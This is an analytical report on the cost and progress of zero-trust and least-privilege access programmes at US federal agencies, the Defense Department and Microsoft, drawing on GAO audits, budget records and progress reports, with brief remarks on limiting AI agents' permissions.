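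Most of the 17 had a plan. Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that 20 of the 22 agencies had fully developed one and that NASA had part of one. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it tracks the work separately across its many component agencies. The five that satisfied GAO were the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs.

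The gaps in the other plans varied. The Commerce Department had not fully documented who was responsible for what, how it would carry out the work, or how it would extend zero trust beyond the first systems. OMB had also asked agencies to record how far zero trust had progressed on each of their most valuable and sensitive systems. According to Bracken, 13 agencies had done this, six had done part of it and three had done none. Without such a record, an agency's managers can't tell where to spend money next. The nine agencies that had not finished their records probably could not calculate a reliable completion rate for those systems either.

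Still, Martorana's percentages and GAO's count don't contradict each other. She was reporting progress toward a set of goals, while GAO was checking documents.

Bracken's headline refers to agencies that have "fully adopted" zero-trust measures, but GAO reviewed the agencies' plans and did not test whether an attacker with a stolen laptop could reach a payroll system. An agency could therefore do well with an excellent plan that nobody had carried out, and would do badly if its paperwork was poor, even if its systems were well protected. GAO's summary page adds to the confusion by stating that the other 17 "are at a higher risk of cyberattacks". The report itself more cautiously says that agencies with incomplete plans may fail to put money and staff where the work needs them, which would raise the risk. That is plausible, but GAO inferred it from the plans. GAO also notes that agencies are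 continuing to implement zero trust on their systems.

Officials gave GAO many reasons for the gaps, including limited staffing and funding. Agencies have an interest in blaming a lack of resources, but OMB's instruction to find the first year's money elsewhere gives their claim some support. Lack of money is a better excuse for not knowing who and what uses an agency's systems, which can take years to find out, than for not writing down who is responsible for a project, which is cheap.

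### Actors before rules

The federal guidance calls the people and programs that use an organization's systems its "actors", which means roughly the same as principals. Nearly five years after M-22-09, GAO recommended that at least four departments fully identify theirs: Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services. Identifying actors is one of the earliest steps in NIST's migration advice.

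The step comes early because an access rule has to specify who or what it applies to. Suppose the invoice company from the opening section has a rule that lets the clerk open supplier records from an up-to-date laptop, but no record of the program that copies invoices into the payment system every night. If administrators block every account that isn't on their list, the program stops and the next morning's invoices are missing from the payment system. If they let unlisted accounts through until someone has time to investigate, an attacker who controls one also gets through.

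Least privilege depends on the same list, because nobody can judge whether an account has more access than its task requires without knowing what the task is and whom to ask about it.

Even an agency with a good plan finds this laborious. Veterans Affairs is one of the five that satisfied GAO. Spaeth, an official there, says in FedTech's *Zero Trust Strategies Help Federal Agencies Improve Visibility and Control* (2026) that teams in large organizations often have incomplete or outdated inventories, and that correcting them takes "significant work" before any meaningful policy can apply. Many of the department's older systems can't support advanced login methods or continuous monitoring, so it has to place the protection around them. To do that safely, it needs to know which data and other systems each one depends on.

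### A plan revised in two months

The Secret Service is a small example of planning and technical work moving at different speeds. Before OMB issued M-22-09, the agency had set itself four milestones: assess its systems against federal guidance, adopt a vendor's cloud services, improve its event logs, and move to IPv6, a newer version of the protocol that gives machines their internet addresses.

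By November 2022 the Secret Service had finished the assessment and made progress on the cloud services and logs, according to GAO's *Secret Service Has Made Progress Toward Zero Trust Architecture, but Work Remains* (2022). But its public-facing systems did not meet OMB's longstanding requirements for IPv6. Its plan also left out some of its zero-trust work, so managers had no single view of the effort. GAO recommended that the agency update the plan and complete the change to IPv6.

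The Secret Service had updated the plan by January 2023. In January 2026, more than three years after the review, it still had not given GAO enough evidence to close the IPv6 recommendation. IPv6 is only loosely connected to zero trust, though GAO notes that it enables extra security features. Part of the delay may also come from documenting the work rather than doing it. Even so, anyone who judged the agency's progress by its plan would have thought it had caught up within two months of the review.

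### The monitoring program and its $10 billion

Agencies got help with their device inventories. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security started the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program (CDM), which supplies tools that detect the hardware and software on an agency's network. The tools send their findings to the agency's dashboard, and a federal dashboard collects data from all the agency dashboards. OMB relied on CDM for the inventories that its zero-trust strategy required.

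The program has had some of the same trouble as Google's inventory. In 2020 GAO found that none of the three agencies it examined had effectively met all the key requirements for managing their devices. Its recommendations included having contractors provide unique hardware identifiers. Homeland Security has since acted on the recommendations addressed to it. But GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) reports that officials at seven agencies said poor data was hampering their security reporting and staff had to correct errors by hand. Of 23 agencies, 21 had not fully implemented the program's network security and data protection tools, and several officials blamed a lack of guidance.

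Despite these problems, officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said the program had helped them reduce their exposure to attack. It had made more progress in finding weaknesses than in the parts of zero trust that control network traffic and protect data.

GAO has estimated that CDM will cost around $10 billion through 2031, but that isn't the cost of federal zero trust. The program began a decade before M-22-09, and much of its work, such as finding insecure settings and known flaws, would be necessary on a trusted network too. It is also hard to say what any one agency spends, because Homeland Security pays for the tools at first and each agency then pays to operate and maintain them.

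Chris DeRusha, a former federal chief information security officer, gave an even larger figure. According to MeriTalk, he put the zero-trust budget request for fiscal year 2024 alone at about $12 billion. MeriTalk gives no breakdown, but the sum probably includes much security spending that agencies would have wanted anyway. Neither figure is a sound basis for estimating what it costs one organization to restrict its principals.

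### What the modernization fund paid for

The Technology Modernization Fund's records are more useful because they cover particular projects. Congress created the fund in 2017 and added $1 billion in 2021. An agency proposes a project, a board of government IT leaders decides whether to fund it, and the agency later repays some or all of the money.

The board announced its first three zero-trust awards in September 2021. It released the money in stages as agencies reached milestones, and reviewed each project every quarter, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Board Awards Projects to Bolster Nation’s Cyber Defenses*. More awards followed. The amounts and dates below come from GAO's *Small Savings Achieved So Far, but Substantial Future Savings Expected* (2026), a review of the whole fund. The first six projects have "zero trust" in their names, and the fund describes the Labor Department's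 project as part of a zero-trust program.

| Agency | Start | Amount approved | Status in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | September 2021 | $9.9 million | Active |
| Department of Education | September 2021 | $20.0 million | Active |
| General Services Administration | September 2021 | $29.8 million | Active |
| Agency for International Development | August 2022 | $5.7 million | Canceled |
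| Agency for Global Media | February 2023 | $6.2 million | Active |
| Health and Human Services, inspector general | April 2023 | $18.0 million | Active |
| Department of Labor | July 2023 | $15.2 million | Active |

Together these awards come to about $105 million, less than 1% of DeRusha's figure for a single year.

The Office of Personnel Management holds sensitive records on millions of current and retired federal employees. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Zero trust networking* reports that the agency received about $7.6 million, less than the board had approved. The money bought new cloud-based tools and paid for an effort to classify the agency's data, which the fund says would "kickstart" the agency's zero-trust work. The agency still planned to retire its older equipment, and until it does, it presumably has to maintain both that equipment and the new tools.

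GCN (2021) reported that the Education Department's award was meant for a two-year program. The department set up a zero-trust office and installed new security tools across 15 branch offices and two data centers, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Zero trust architecture (ZTA)*. It also automated part of its response to security incidents. The department has committed $19.6 million of the $20 million award. The fund records no delay, but GAO still listed the project as active in June 2025, almost four years after it began. Both records could be correct if the board agreed to later milestones.

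The Technology Modernization Fund now lists the projects at both agencies as inactive. According to the fund's *Our investments*, this label covers projects that reached their milestones as well as those that ended early, so it doesn't show that these projects succeeded.

Education is also one of the four departments that GAO told to fully identify their actors. Its plan fell short on this early step even though the department had spent nearly $20 million on an office, tools and network equipment. GAO's finding concerns the plan, and the new tools may well have made the department safer.

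GSA received the largest of the awards and is among the five agencies that satisfied GAO. Its project covers a new sign-in system, network protection that extends to its public buildings' security network, and better detection of attacks, including those on digital services the whole government uses. The agency has committed $27.3 million. The project started in 2021, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *Advancing zero trust* still lists it as active.

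### Why an award is not a full cost

Education's $20 million award understates the cost of moving a mid-sized federal department to zero trust, because the department had begun earlier and paid for that work from other budgets. Hernandez said in 2022 that the department's work on identity and data was already on solid ground and that it would use the award for the next stage, MeriTalk reported. The Labor Department also used its award to speed up a project already under way, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Enhancing security of DOL data and applications*.

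An award also leaves out the yearly cost of operation after the project ends and the time staff elsewhere in the agency spend on the change, since their salaries come from the ordinary budget. Homeland Security may also have paid for some of the agency's monitoring tools through CDM.

An award can also overstate the cost of restricting access. Education spent part of its award on a new network linking its branch offices, which has other benefits, and GSA's project protects services that other agencies use. No published breakdown of either award separates these items from access control. On balance, the awards probably understate the full cost, because they omit most staff time and all later years of operation, but nobody knows by how much.

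Savings are unlikely to close the gap. GAO's review of the fund found that agencies expected no savings from 37 of the 68 projects, which had other aims, such as reducing security risks. The Agency for International Development expected its $5.7 million zero-trust project to save $135,299, and it saved $137,000, about 2% of the investment. That figure counts only reduced spending, not any attacks the project prevented or time it saved employees. Google's team believed that time savings had more than covered the cost of BeyondCorp, but the federal records contain no comparable estimate.

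The savings forecasts have often been wrong. Six completed projects across the fund had expected savings and had at least a full year to achieve them. Four of these missed their targets or were on course to miss them. Veterans Affairs at first expected to save about $210 million from its project to modernize how veterans prove their identity, which was still active. In June 2026, its officials told GAO they now expected $35 million because the department was still paying for identity verification licenses that its earlier estimate had left out.

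## The US Defense Department and its 2027 deadline

The Defense Department gave itself about five years to reach its first level of zero trust, while the civilian agencies had less than three. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) recounts the history. Congress ordered the work in a December 2021 law, which required the department to write a strategy within 270 days. The department's components, including the military services, commands and defense agencies, then had a year to submit their own plans. The strategy came out on October 21, 2022, a few weeks late, and set a deadline of September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027.

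The deadline applies to ordinary IT on the department's unclassified and secret networks, according to *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025). Weapons and industrial equipment need separate rules. The director of the department's zero-trust office told the auditors that continuously verifying the processes inside a weapon system could delay the release of a munition and make a mission fail.

### From a principle to 152 activities

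An instruction like "assume the network is compromised" gives an administrator little to act on, so the strategy divides zero trust into seven areas: users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation and monitoring. These areas contain 45 capabilities, which are divided into 152 activities. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) assigns 91 to the "target" level, which components must reach by the 2027 deadline. The other 61 are "advanced" and due by fiscal year 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*.

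The Department of Defense's list gives least privilege, for example, which is a capability in the area of users, a single activity called "Deny User by Default Policy". To complete it, a component has to work out which functions and data in each application require a particular role, and change the application to refuse everyone else. It also has to review privileged users' permissions, remove any they don't need, and set up regular audits. A component with several hundred applications might have to repeat much of this for each one, but the work would still count as one activity out of 91.

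The activity also covers excess permissions held by the accounts that applications and services use. OMB's draft strategy set no target for them. An AI agent's own account would presumably belong in this group.

### Discovery, foundations and integration

The National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems, published a suggested order for the 91 activities in January 2026. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) puts 14 in a discovery phase, 36 in a phase that builds a secure foundation, and 41 in a phase that begins to integrate the separate tools. Components may adapt the order to their own systems. They already had a list of which activities depend on which, but the NSA's guidelines came out less than 21 months before the deadline.

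Discovery means collecting information about users, devices, applications and data. In the activity "Inventory User", a component identifies its ordinary and privileged users, decides which record of them is authoritative, and finds the applications that manage their own accounts. Accounts in those applications can stay active after a person leaves the job. For example, if a supply office's ordering program keeps its own list of users, a sergeant who transferred two years ago may still be able to sign in.

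Foundation work includes controlling administrators' powers. In the first part of "Implement System and Migrate Privileged Users", a component buys a privileged access management system, which controls and records the use of powerful accounts. Staff then determine which applications can work with the system and move the easy ones to it. Administrators who had permanent, direct control of a server now have to go through the system to get that control.

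"Rule Based Dynamic Access Pt1" is a good example of an activity that requires integration. Applications start to limit each function according to facts about the user, the device and the circumstances. Wherever possible, administrators receive only the extra powers a job requires, and only when they need them. This replaces standing access, but it works only if the identity records, login system, privileged access system and applications can exchange information. The department's list also makes the activity depend on "Inventory User".

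### What 14% measures

In February 2025, with 31 months left before its deadline, the department had completed 14% of its target-level activities across 58 components, according to *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025). Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero-trust office, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done".

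Kipe singled out two areas that were behind, identity management across the department and data tagging, which labels information by its sensitivity and by who may use it. Without these labels, software can't reliably apply a rule about sensitive files. Kipe hoped to have tools for both areas by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance*.

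The 14% figure is almost two years old and is a poor guide to where the department stands now, but the department does not appear to have published a newer overall percentage. Defense One (2025) reported that in September 2025 the department still had dozens of detailed component plans to review.

The 14% figure was hard to interpret even when it was new. Breaking Defense's headline put the Pentagon "14% of the way" to compliance, which would be accurate only if all the activities required similar effort, and they don't. In its rough planning estimates, the department allows almost two and a half times as long for "Inventory User" as for setting up an organization's login system with a second proof of identity. Those estimates cover only time, and the staff and money needed could differ even more.

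The percentage is also misleading because the easy work comes first. A component can count the first part of that activity as complete after moving the easy applications to the privileged access system. It is then halfway through on paper, but the remaining applications resemble Google's long tail. The second part covers these "more challenging" applications and exceptions for those that can't move at all.

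Components can complete some activities while old access remains. One activity requires them to register devices and software accounts with a central identity service. Its stated end state allows each device or account to be registered, covered by an exception or marked for retirement. This is sensible, since a single obsolete machine could otherwise keep a component from completing the activity, but a component with a thousand exceptions gets the same credit as one with none.

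Components may not have been counting in the same way. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* describes a daylong review in April 2025 with more than 100 participants. It lists "undefined criteria for completion" among the factors complicating progress and says the Air Force's zero-trust office will write clear criteria.

The 14% figure may also have made the department look further behind than it was. Kipe said the completed work was in areas where it could stop an attacker's lateral movement, a large part of the purpose of zero trust. And many activities may finish together. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks and other IT services for much of the department, has built a package of zero-trust tools called Thunderdome. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that by January 2025 the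 package covered 85 of the 91 target activities. A small agency that adopts Thunderdome still has to configure its own systems and rules, but it could complete dozens of activities in a short time.

Progress can be very uneven, as it was at Google, so simple extrapolation is unreliable. The department took 28 months after publishing the strategy to reach 14%, and at that pace it would reach only about 30% by the deadline. The number of applications and accounts that still rely on old access would be a better measure of the remaining work.

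### Agencies waiting for one another

The Inspector General's auditors examined 11 of the 45 component plans that the law required. Seven were complete and on time.

The Defense Media Activity, which produces the department's news and broadcasts, could not say what it needed to buy because it didn't fully know what IT equipment and systems it had. It later told GAO that it had identified its networks and systems and was working on identifying the hardware and software in each. GAO found a similar gap in the plans of several civilian departments.

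In the other three cases, officials had been relying on someone else:

- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting for DISA to determine what Thunderdome would offer.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency had submitted no plan because DISA hosts its systems and it needed information from DISA. It sent one in December 2024, as the audit was ending.
- The National Guard Bureau believed that the Army and Air Force plans would cover its systems. It submitted its own plan 107 days late, with none of the required elements.

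A shared service means dozens of agencies do not each have to build the same thing, but they may all have to wait if it is late or its scope is unclear. DISA objected that some of the audit's information was out of date and that Thunderdome had been in production since February 2024. The zero-trust office had told the finance service that it still needed an overall plan even if it used another agency's tools.

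DISA has since received permission to speed up the move to zero trust for defense agencies outside the military services and combatant commands, according to an official quoted by MeriTalk. She expected a mix of old and new systems because not every agency uses the cloud.

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 major business software programs, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. As of March 2025, four had no plan to implement zero trust by the deadline. The other 20 reported that zero trust was part of their security framework, but they had not necessarily finished implementing it. Seven of the 24 had also reported schedule delays since January 2023, with a median delay of 15 months. Another 15-month delay would have used up half the time left before the deadline.

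### Still shopping for an identity system

On November 6, 2026, less than eleven months before the deadline, DISA asked companies to propose a prototype for a new department-wide identity system. In *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, Mitchell (2026) reports that DISA's notice calls such a system the "critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust design. Companies had until November 30 to respond. DISA must provide a department-wide identity service for networks up to the secret level by September 2027.

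DISA wants to modernize the department's shared identity system, and the notice lists serious faults in the current one. Its user directories are fragmented, and the service that lets people use systems outside their own branch is very slow. Rule-based dynamic access requires reassessing a user's attributes as circumstances change, which the system's older authorization methods can't do. Some workflows also violate the department's financial controls by failing to separate roles properly. The invoice company would have the same kind of fault if it let one clerk both change a supplier's bank details and release the payment.

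DISA also has to replace the system without unscheduled downtime in the military systems that depend on it. If a new identity service fails, people can lose access to everything behind it at once.

The number of users adds to the difficulty. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles about 1.4 million separate logons, MeriTalk reported. It has to give access to retirees, family members and people applying for their first security clearance, many of whom don't have the smart card that defense staff use to sign in.

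Kipe's hope of having identity tools by September 2025 therefore looks too optimistic, at least for the department as a whole. Individual components run their own identity systems and may be much further along. But some of the 91 activities require a component's system to connect to the department's, and replacing the shared system this late could mean redoing some of the work of connecting them.

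### The $977 million request

The department requested $977 million for its "Zero Trust Architecture (ZTA) transition efforts" in fiscal year 2025. GovWin IQ's *Defense IT and Cyberspace Activities FY 2025 Budget Highlights* attributes the figure to the department's overview of that year's request, the *Defense Budget Overview* (2024). C4ISRNET (2024) reported the same amount when the request came out. Actual spending may have differed.

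GovWin IQ lists the amount as one line, with no breakdown into software, equipment and labor. The department requests another $299 million on a separate line to modernize identity management, although it counts that work among its zero-trust activities. The two lines total almost $1.3 billion. As with the civilian awards, other budgets probably pay for most of the staff time.

For fiscal year 2024, the department requested $890 million for the transition, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2024 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Outlook*. That is less than a tenth of the $12 billion that Chris DeRusha gave as the federal zero-trust request for the same year. Different definitions of zero-trust spending probably explain much of the gap. The trend after 2025 is unknown because, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights*, the department's 2026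 overview gave no dollar amounts for these items.

The transition request also doesn't show what the finished system will cost to run. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, told a conference in November 2026 that operating a zero-trust network is "non-trivial". Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, reports that he warned that a military command can't simply be given such a complex system and expected to run it. Its staff must learn to set the controls so that the right data still gets through during a fight, and DISA is developing the training alongside the technology.

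Stanton also wants AI agents to help defend the network, because human operators can't keep up with attackers who use AI. He said the department first has to simplify and standardize its systems, because an automated change to one setting could have serious effects elsewhere.

He saw no need for separate defenses against commercial AI models that break into a network by accident, because the same controls keep an AI system out whether or not anyone intended the attack. That is reasonable for an intruder, but it doesn't cover an agent that misuses permissions the department gave it.

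### The Cloud One breach

Reuters reported on November 27, 2026, that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. The story, which The Straits Times published as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. Two of them said the breach was discovered during upgrade work within the previous month or so. One said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of the platform that manages the rest.

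Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole any data. The Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), a follow-up on December 3, reported experts' view that the breach shows that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state". But Reuters did not report which access controls Cloud One had in place or whether the intruders got past them, so its account is not evidence that zero trust failed or was missing there.

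The reported response is more relevant to the cost of restricting access. According to Reuters' sources, the Air Force paused moving back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. A planned migration gives an organization time to find out who needs such rights before it removes them, but after a breach it may have to remove them first. Updates to applications already on the platform were also blocked, so Air Force staff could not install fixes while the technology industry was disclosing new serious software flaws.

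## Microsoft's removal of old access after two intrusions

Microsoft also had to remove access in a hurry after intruders had used it. In November 2023, after an intrusion earlier that year, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a multi-year program to change how it designs, builds, tests and runs its products and its own systems. It sped up the program after another intrusion in January 2024. The program covers much more than access, but it is unusually relevant to AI agents because much of the access Microsoft withdrew belonged to software.

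### What the intruders found

In the 2023 intrusion, hackers obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Applications accept these tokens as proof of who a user is. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens and get into other people's email. The intrusion affected 22 organizations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated and blamed a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft had no automatic process for replacing the old key. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft traced the key to a file from April 2021, which would mean that it still worked about two years later.

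In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group with ties to the Russian state had read some of its corporate email. The group got in through what Microsoft called "a legacy non-production test tenant account", which did not require a second proof of identity, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. A tenant is a separate environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own users, applications and settings. From that account the group reached an application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment", according to The Stack's *Microsoft CISO Igor Tsyganskiy*.

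A test environment usually contains little worth stealing, which may be why nobody had secured this one. It was dangerous because the application connected it to important systems. An inventory that listed the environment only as "test" would not have shown that connection, so Microsoft also needed a record of what each application could reach from it.

### What Microsoft removed

The figures below come from a May 2024 update by Microsoft (2024) and from the initiative's four progress reports and their summaries: the *September 2024 progress report* (2024), *Securing our future* (April 2025), an online summary of the November 2025 report, and *Securing our future* (July 2026).

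| | May 2024 | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications removed | 730,000 | over 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
| Tenants removed | over 1.7 million | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | 560,000 more | – |
| Tokens checked with standard identity tools | – | over 73% | 90% | over 94% | – |
| Credentials confined to one security boundary | – | – | about 94% | about 98% | 98.7% |

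The first four columns account for only about 813,000 of the applications in the total, so Microsoft either removed almost 600,000 more in the eight months before July 2026 or changed what it counted.

Microsoft also changed its description of the first 730,000 applications. In May 2024 it described them as "out-of-lifecycle or not meeting current SFI standards", and in September it called them unused. People may still be using an application that fails a standard, so the clean-up may have disrupted more work than the later description implies.

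It is also unclear whose tenants Microsoft removed. The program covers tenants belonging to Microsoft, companies it acquired and individual employees. But Microsoft's stated objective includes maintaining the "commercial relationship of tenants", which suggests that some of the removed tenants belonged to customers.

Neither count measures how much risk Microsoft eliminated. An idle application with no permissions is nearly harmless, but the January 2024 intruders needed only one application with elevated access. Microsoft has not published how many of the removed applications had powerful permissions.

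The percentages for standard identity tools measure tokens, not applications. An application has to check that a token is genuine before accepting it. When each team writes its own code for this, some make mistakes, so Microsoft wants every application to use the same well-tested code. A few busy services probably handle most of the tokens, and Microsoft could reach 94% by converting those while many small applications still ran their own code. The remaining 6% could therefore require a large share of the work.

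### Replacing long-lived credentials

Microsoft's quickest way to make a stolen credential less useful was to replace it. By May 2024 the company had replaced 98% of the credentials that its production applications used. Any stolen copies of the old credentials stopped working, but the applications could still do everything they could before.

Microsoft also cut the lifespan of personal access tokens to seven days. Its developers use these strings of characters to let scripts sign in to the company's engineering systems without a person entering a password. A leaked token now expires within a week, but anyone whose script depends on one has to renew it every week or find another way to sign in.

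For connections between services, Microsoft prefers managed identities, whose credentials the cloud platform creates and replaces automatically, so developers don't have to copy passwords into files and remember to change them. By April 2025 the company had restricted 4.4 million managed identities in production to particular network locations, so someone who stole a credential would also have to connect from an allowed location. It had also moved its most important signing keys into secure hardware and automated their replacement, which addressed the weakness the Cyber Safety Review Board had found.

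Developers also leave credentials in program code, where anyone who can read the code can copy them. The November 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* puts "detection and remediation of live secrets in code" at 99.5%. That figure can't include credentials the scanners didn't recognize.

### How to retire an unused application

Microsoft has not published the procedure it used on its own applications, but it tells customers how to find applications to consider removing. Its identity service, Entra ID, records the tokens it issues. Microsoft flags an application that calls other applications if it has received no token for 90 days. It flags an application that other applications call if none of them has requested a token for it in that time. It also flags applications that were created but never used.

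Some working applications would look idle by this test because they don't need their own tokens, or because they help other applications get tokens. Microsoft exempts these from the recommendation. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's guidance, an administrator then has to decide whether each remaining application is still needed.

Hidden dependencies complicate that decision. Ninety days is longer than Google's 30-day tests, but a program that runs only at year-end would still look unused. The log also doesn't show what the application was for, so someone has to find its owner. A careful administrator would disable the application before deleting it, wait until the next time anyone might need it, and turn it back on if something failed. Waiting a full year for each application is safe but leaves the access in place, or at least easy to restore, during that year.

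Microsoft was still building the records it needed for this. By September 2024 it had entered 23,000 applications into the system that its emergency responders use to identify an application and its owner. Microsoft has not reported how many of the removed applications it had to restore, or how much work the removals interrupted. Google did publish the share of support issues that its migration caused.

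Tenants need similar treatment. In *Secure all tenants and their resources*, Microsoft describes first finding every tenant, then sorting them by purpose: production, everyday office work, supporting uses such as testing, or short-lived experiments. Each category has default rules, and regular audits identify tenants to close. Microsoft says this work requires central ownership and automation, among other things, and may require redesigning access.

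Some old systems can't be switched off until other systems stop using them. Microsoft's *Decommission on-prem federation servers* covers a common example, the servers that companies once ran in their own buildings to sign employees in to outside applications. The company first has to move every dependent application to the new sign-in service, which is the harder part. It can then remove the old trust settings, update its network addresses and shut the servers down. Microsoft had retired its own federation servers from its office environment by November 2025.

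### Closing the door behind old applications

Mark Russinovich, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, writes in *Building security that lasts* that some applications using Microsoft's consumer accounts relied on pinned certificates. These applications would accept only one particular certificate when making a connection. Engineers had once considered this a strong protection, but it made a compromised or expired certificate very hard to replace. He adds that new services had no safe way to connect at scale without copying this arrangement.

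Removing the old method at once would have caused outages, so the team changed the code to stop new applications from using pinned certificates and put existing applications on a temporary list that let them continue. An application left the list only after it had fully moved to the new method.

Microsoft's list of exceptions was limited to applications already using the old method, so it could only shrink, whereas Google's exceptions had kept spreading to more people.

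The same approach would suit a company with too many broadly privileged AI agents. It could immediately stop creating agents that share an employee's login, then narrow each existing agent's access as it worked out what that agent needs.

### Narrowing access that was still in use

Unused access is relatively easy to remove because few people depend on it. Restricting an AI agent that answers suppliers every day is harder. The closest comparison in the initiative is Microsoft's work on high-privilege access in Microsoft 365, its package of office software.

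Tech Newsday's *Microsoft eliminates high-privilege access flaws in Microsoft 365* (2025) explains that high-privilege access lets an application impersonate users and open their content without properly proving which user it is acting for. For example, a service that books meeting rooms might need to check one employee's calendar but have permission to read everyone's. An intruder who takes over that service can then read every calendar.

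In July 2025 Microsoft described three steps. Its engineers first reviewed all existing Microsoft 365 applications and their connections to the services that supply their data. They then began to retire the older sign-in protocols that allowed such broad access. Finally, they sped up enforcement of new protocols that limit each connection to what the task requires. In many cases they also had to redesign the underlying systems to keep customers' existing uses working.

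By then the work had removed more than 1,000 "high-privilege application scenarios" and involved more than 200 engineers. Microsoft did not say how long the work had taken or define a scenario precisely. Each scenario would have taken about ten weeks of one engineer's time if 200 engineers had worked on the project full-time for a year, or about one week if they had spent a tenth of their time on it. This range is wide, but it is more useful than a total for the whole initiative because it covers little besides narrowing software permissions.

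Microsoft reported that its program to reduce high-privilege access was 78% complete by November 2025. The last part of Google's migration was the hardest, so the remaining 22% of Microsoft's program may well take more than 22% of the effort.

### The equivalent of 34,000 engineers

Microsoft's most quoted figure for the work involved is far larger. In September 2024 it reported dedicating "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers" to the initiative, but did not say over what period. In April 2025 it said the total effort since the start was equal to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. For comparison, the company had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers.

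Microsoft did not explain which 11 months its April 2025 figure covered, when the initiative was about 17 months old, or how it had counted. The word "equivalent" suggests that it added up portions of many people's time. The May 2024 update mentioned "thousands of engineers being redeployed", which also suggests that fewer than 34,000 people left their other work. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote of the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security, without stating a period, and it would be wrong to add that number to the earlier one.

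The larger problem is what the total includes. Microsoft divides the initiative's engineering work into six areas:

- identities and secrets
- tenants and production systems
- networks
- the systems that engineers use to build software
- detection of attacks
- response to newly found flaws

Least privilege is part of the first four areas, but they also include much other work, such as moving keys into secure hardware and recording the maintenance status of network equipment. The last two areas mostly cover logs, alarms and faster repairs. Much of the effort also improved products that Microsoft sells, and a company that only uses those products would not have to repeat that work.

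It is also unclear how much of the work was additional. Microsoft would have fixed security flaws and replaced old equipment without the initiative. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt development of its main software as it had for a security campaign 22 years earlier. Whether development halted is a better measure of disruption than of size, but the fact that it continued is a reason to doubt that 34,000 engineers stopped their other work.

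Dividing the total by the number of applications removed would therefore give a meaningless figure. The size of Microsoft's systems, which Russinovich puts at more than 20,000 cloud services and 134,000 code repositories, makes the figure even harder to apply elsewhere. Paul Robichaux, who reviewed the April 2025 report in Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, warns readers against copying Microsoft's measures wholesale, because they probably have less money, time and attention than Microsoft.

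### Pay, performance reviews and weekly meetings

Few of the people who had to do this work specialized in security. A product team gains little from investigating an old application, and may get the blame if removing it breaks something. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella made security the company's top priority, and Microsoft changed several incentives to match.

Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security performance, though the September 2024 report doesn't specify how much. From fiscal year 2025, every employee's performance review included security as a "Core Priority". The senior leadership team reviewed the initiative weekly, and the board received quarterly updates. Microsoft also appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers, each accountable for an area such as Azure, gaming or identity. If a difficult application remained in one of those areas,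 its deputy would have to explain why. Google had struggled to find such a person for some of its longest-lasting exceptions.

Microsoft acknowledged in the same report that developers tend to work around security requirements that slow them down, and it concluded that each new standard should also make their work easier. For example, employees who need a tenant for an experiment can get one from a system that applies secure settings and limits how long the tenant lasts. This is quicker than setting one up by hand, and the time limit keeps the tenant from becoming another forgotten test environment.

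Russinovich credits the link to executive pay with measurable improvements, such as fewer credentials left in code, but gives no measurements. Microsoft introduced the pay rule, the reviews, the training and new tools at about the same time, just after two embarrassing intrusions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the pay rule contributed. Robichaux finds it difficult to judge from the outside whether the initiative as a whole is working.

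### Fixes that came undone

Russinovich writes that teams initially fixed weaknesses, met their targets and "turned dashboards green", but some of the same faults reappeared in new projects. Some fixes had no clear owner and no automatic enforcement, and staff moved to other work after delivering them. Targets may have encouraged this, because a manager who must report a good number at the next meeting has more reason to clean up quickly than to prevent the problem from returning.

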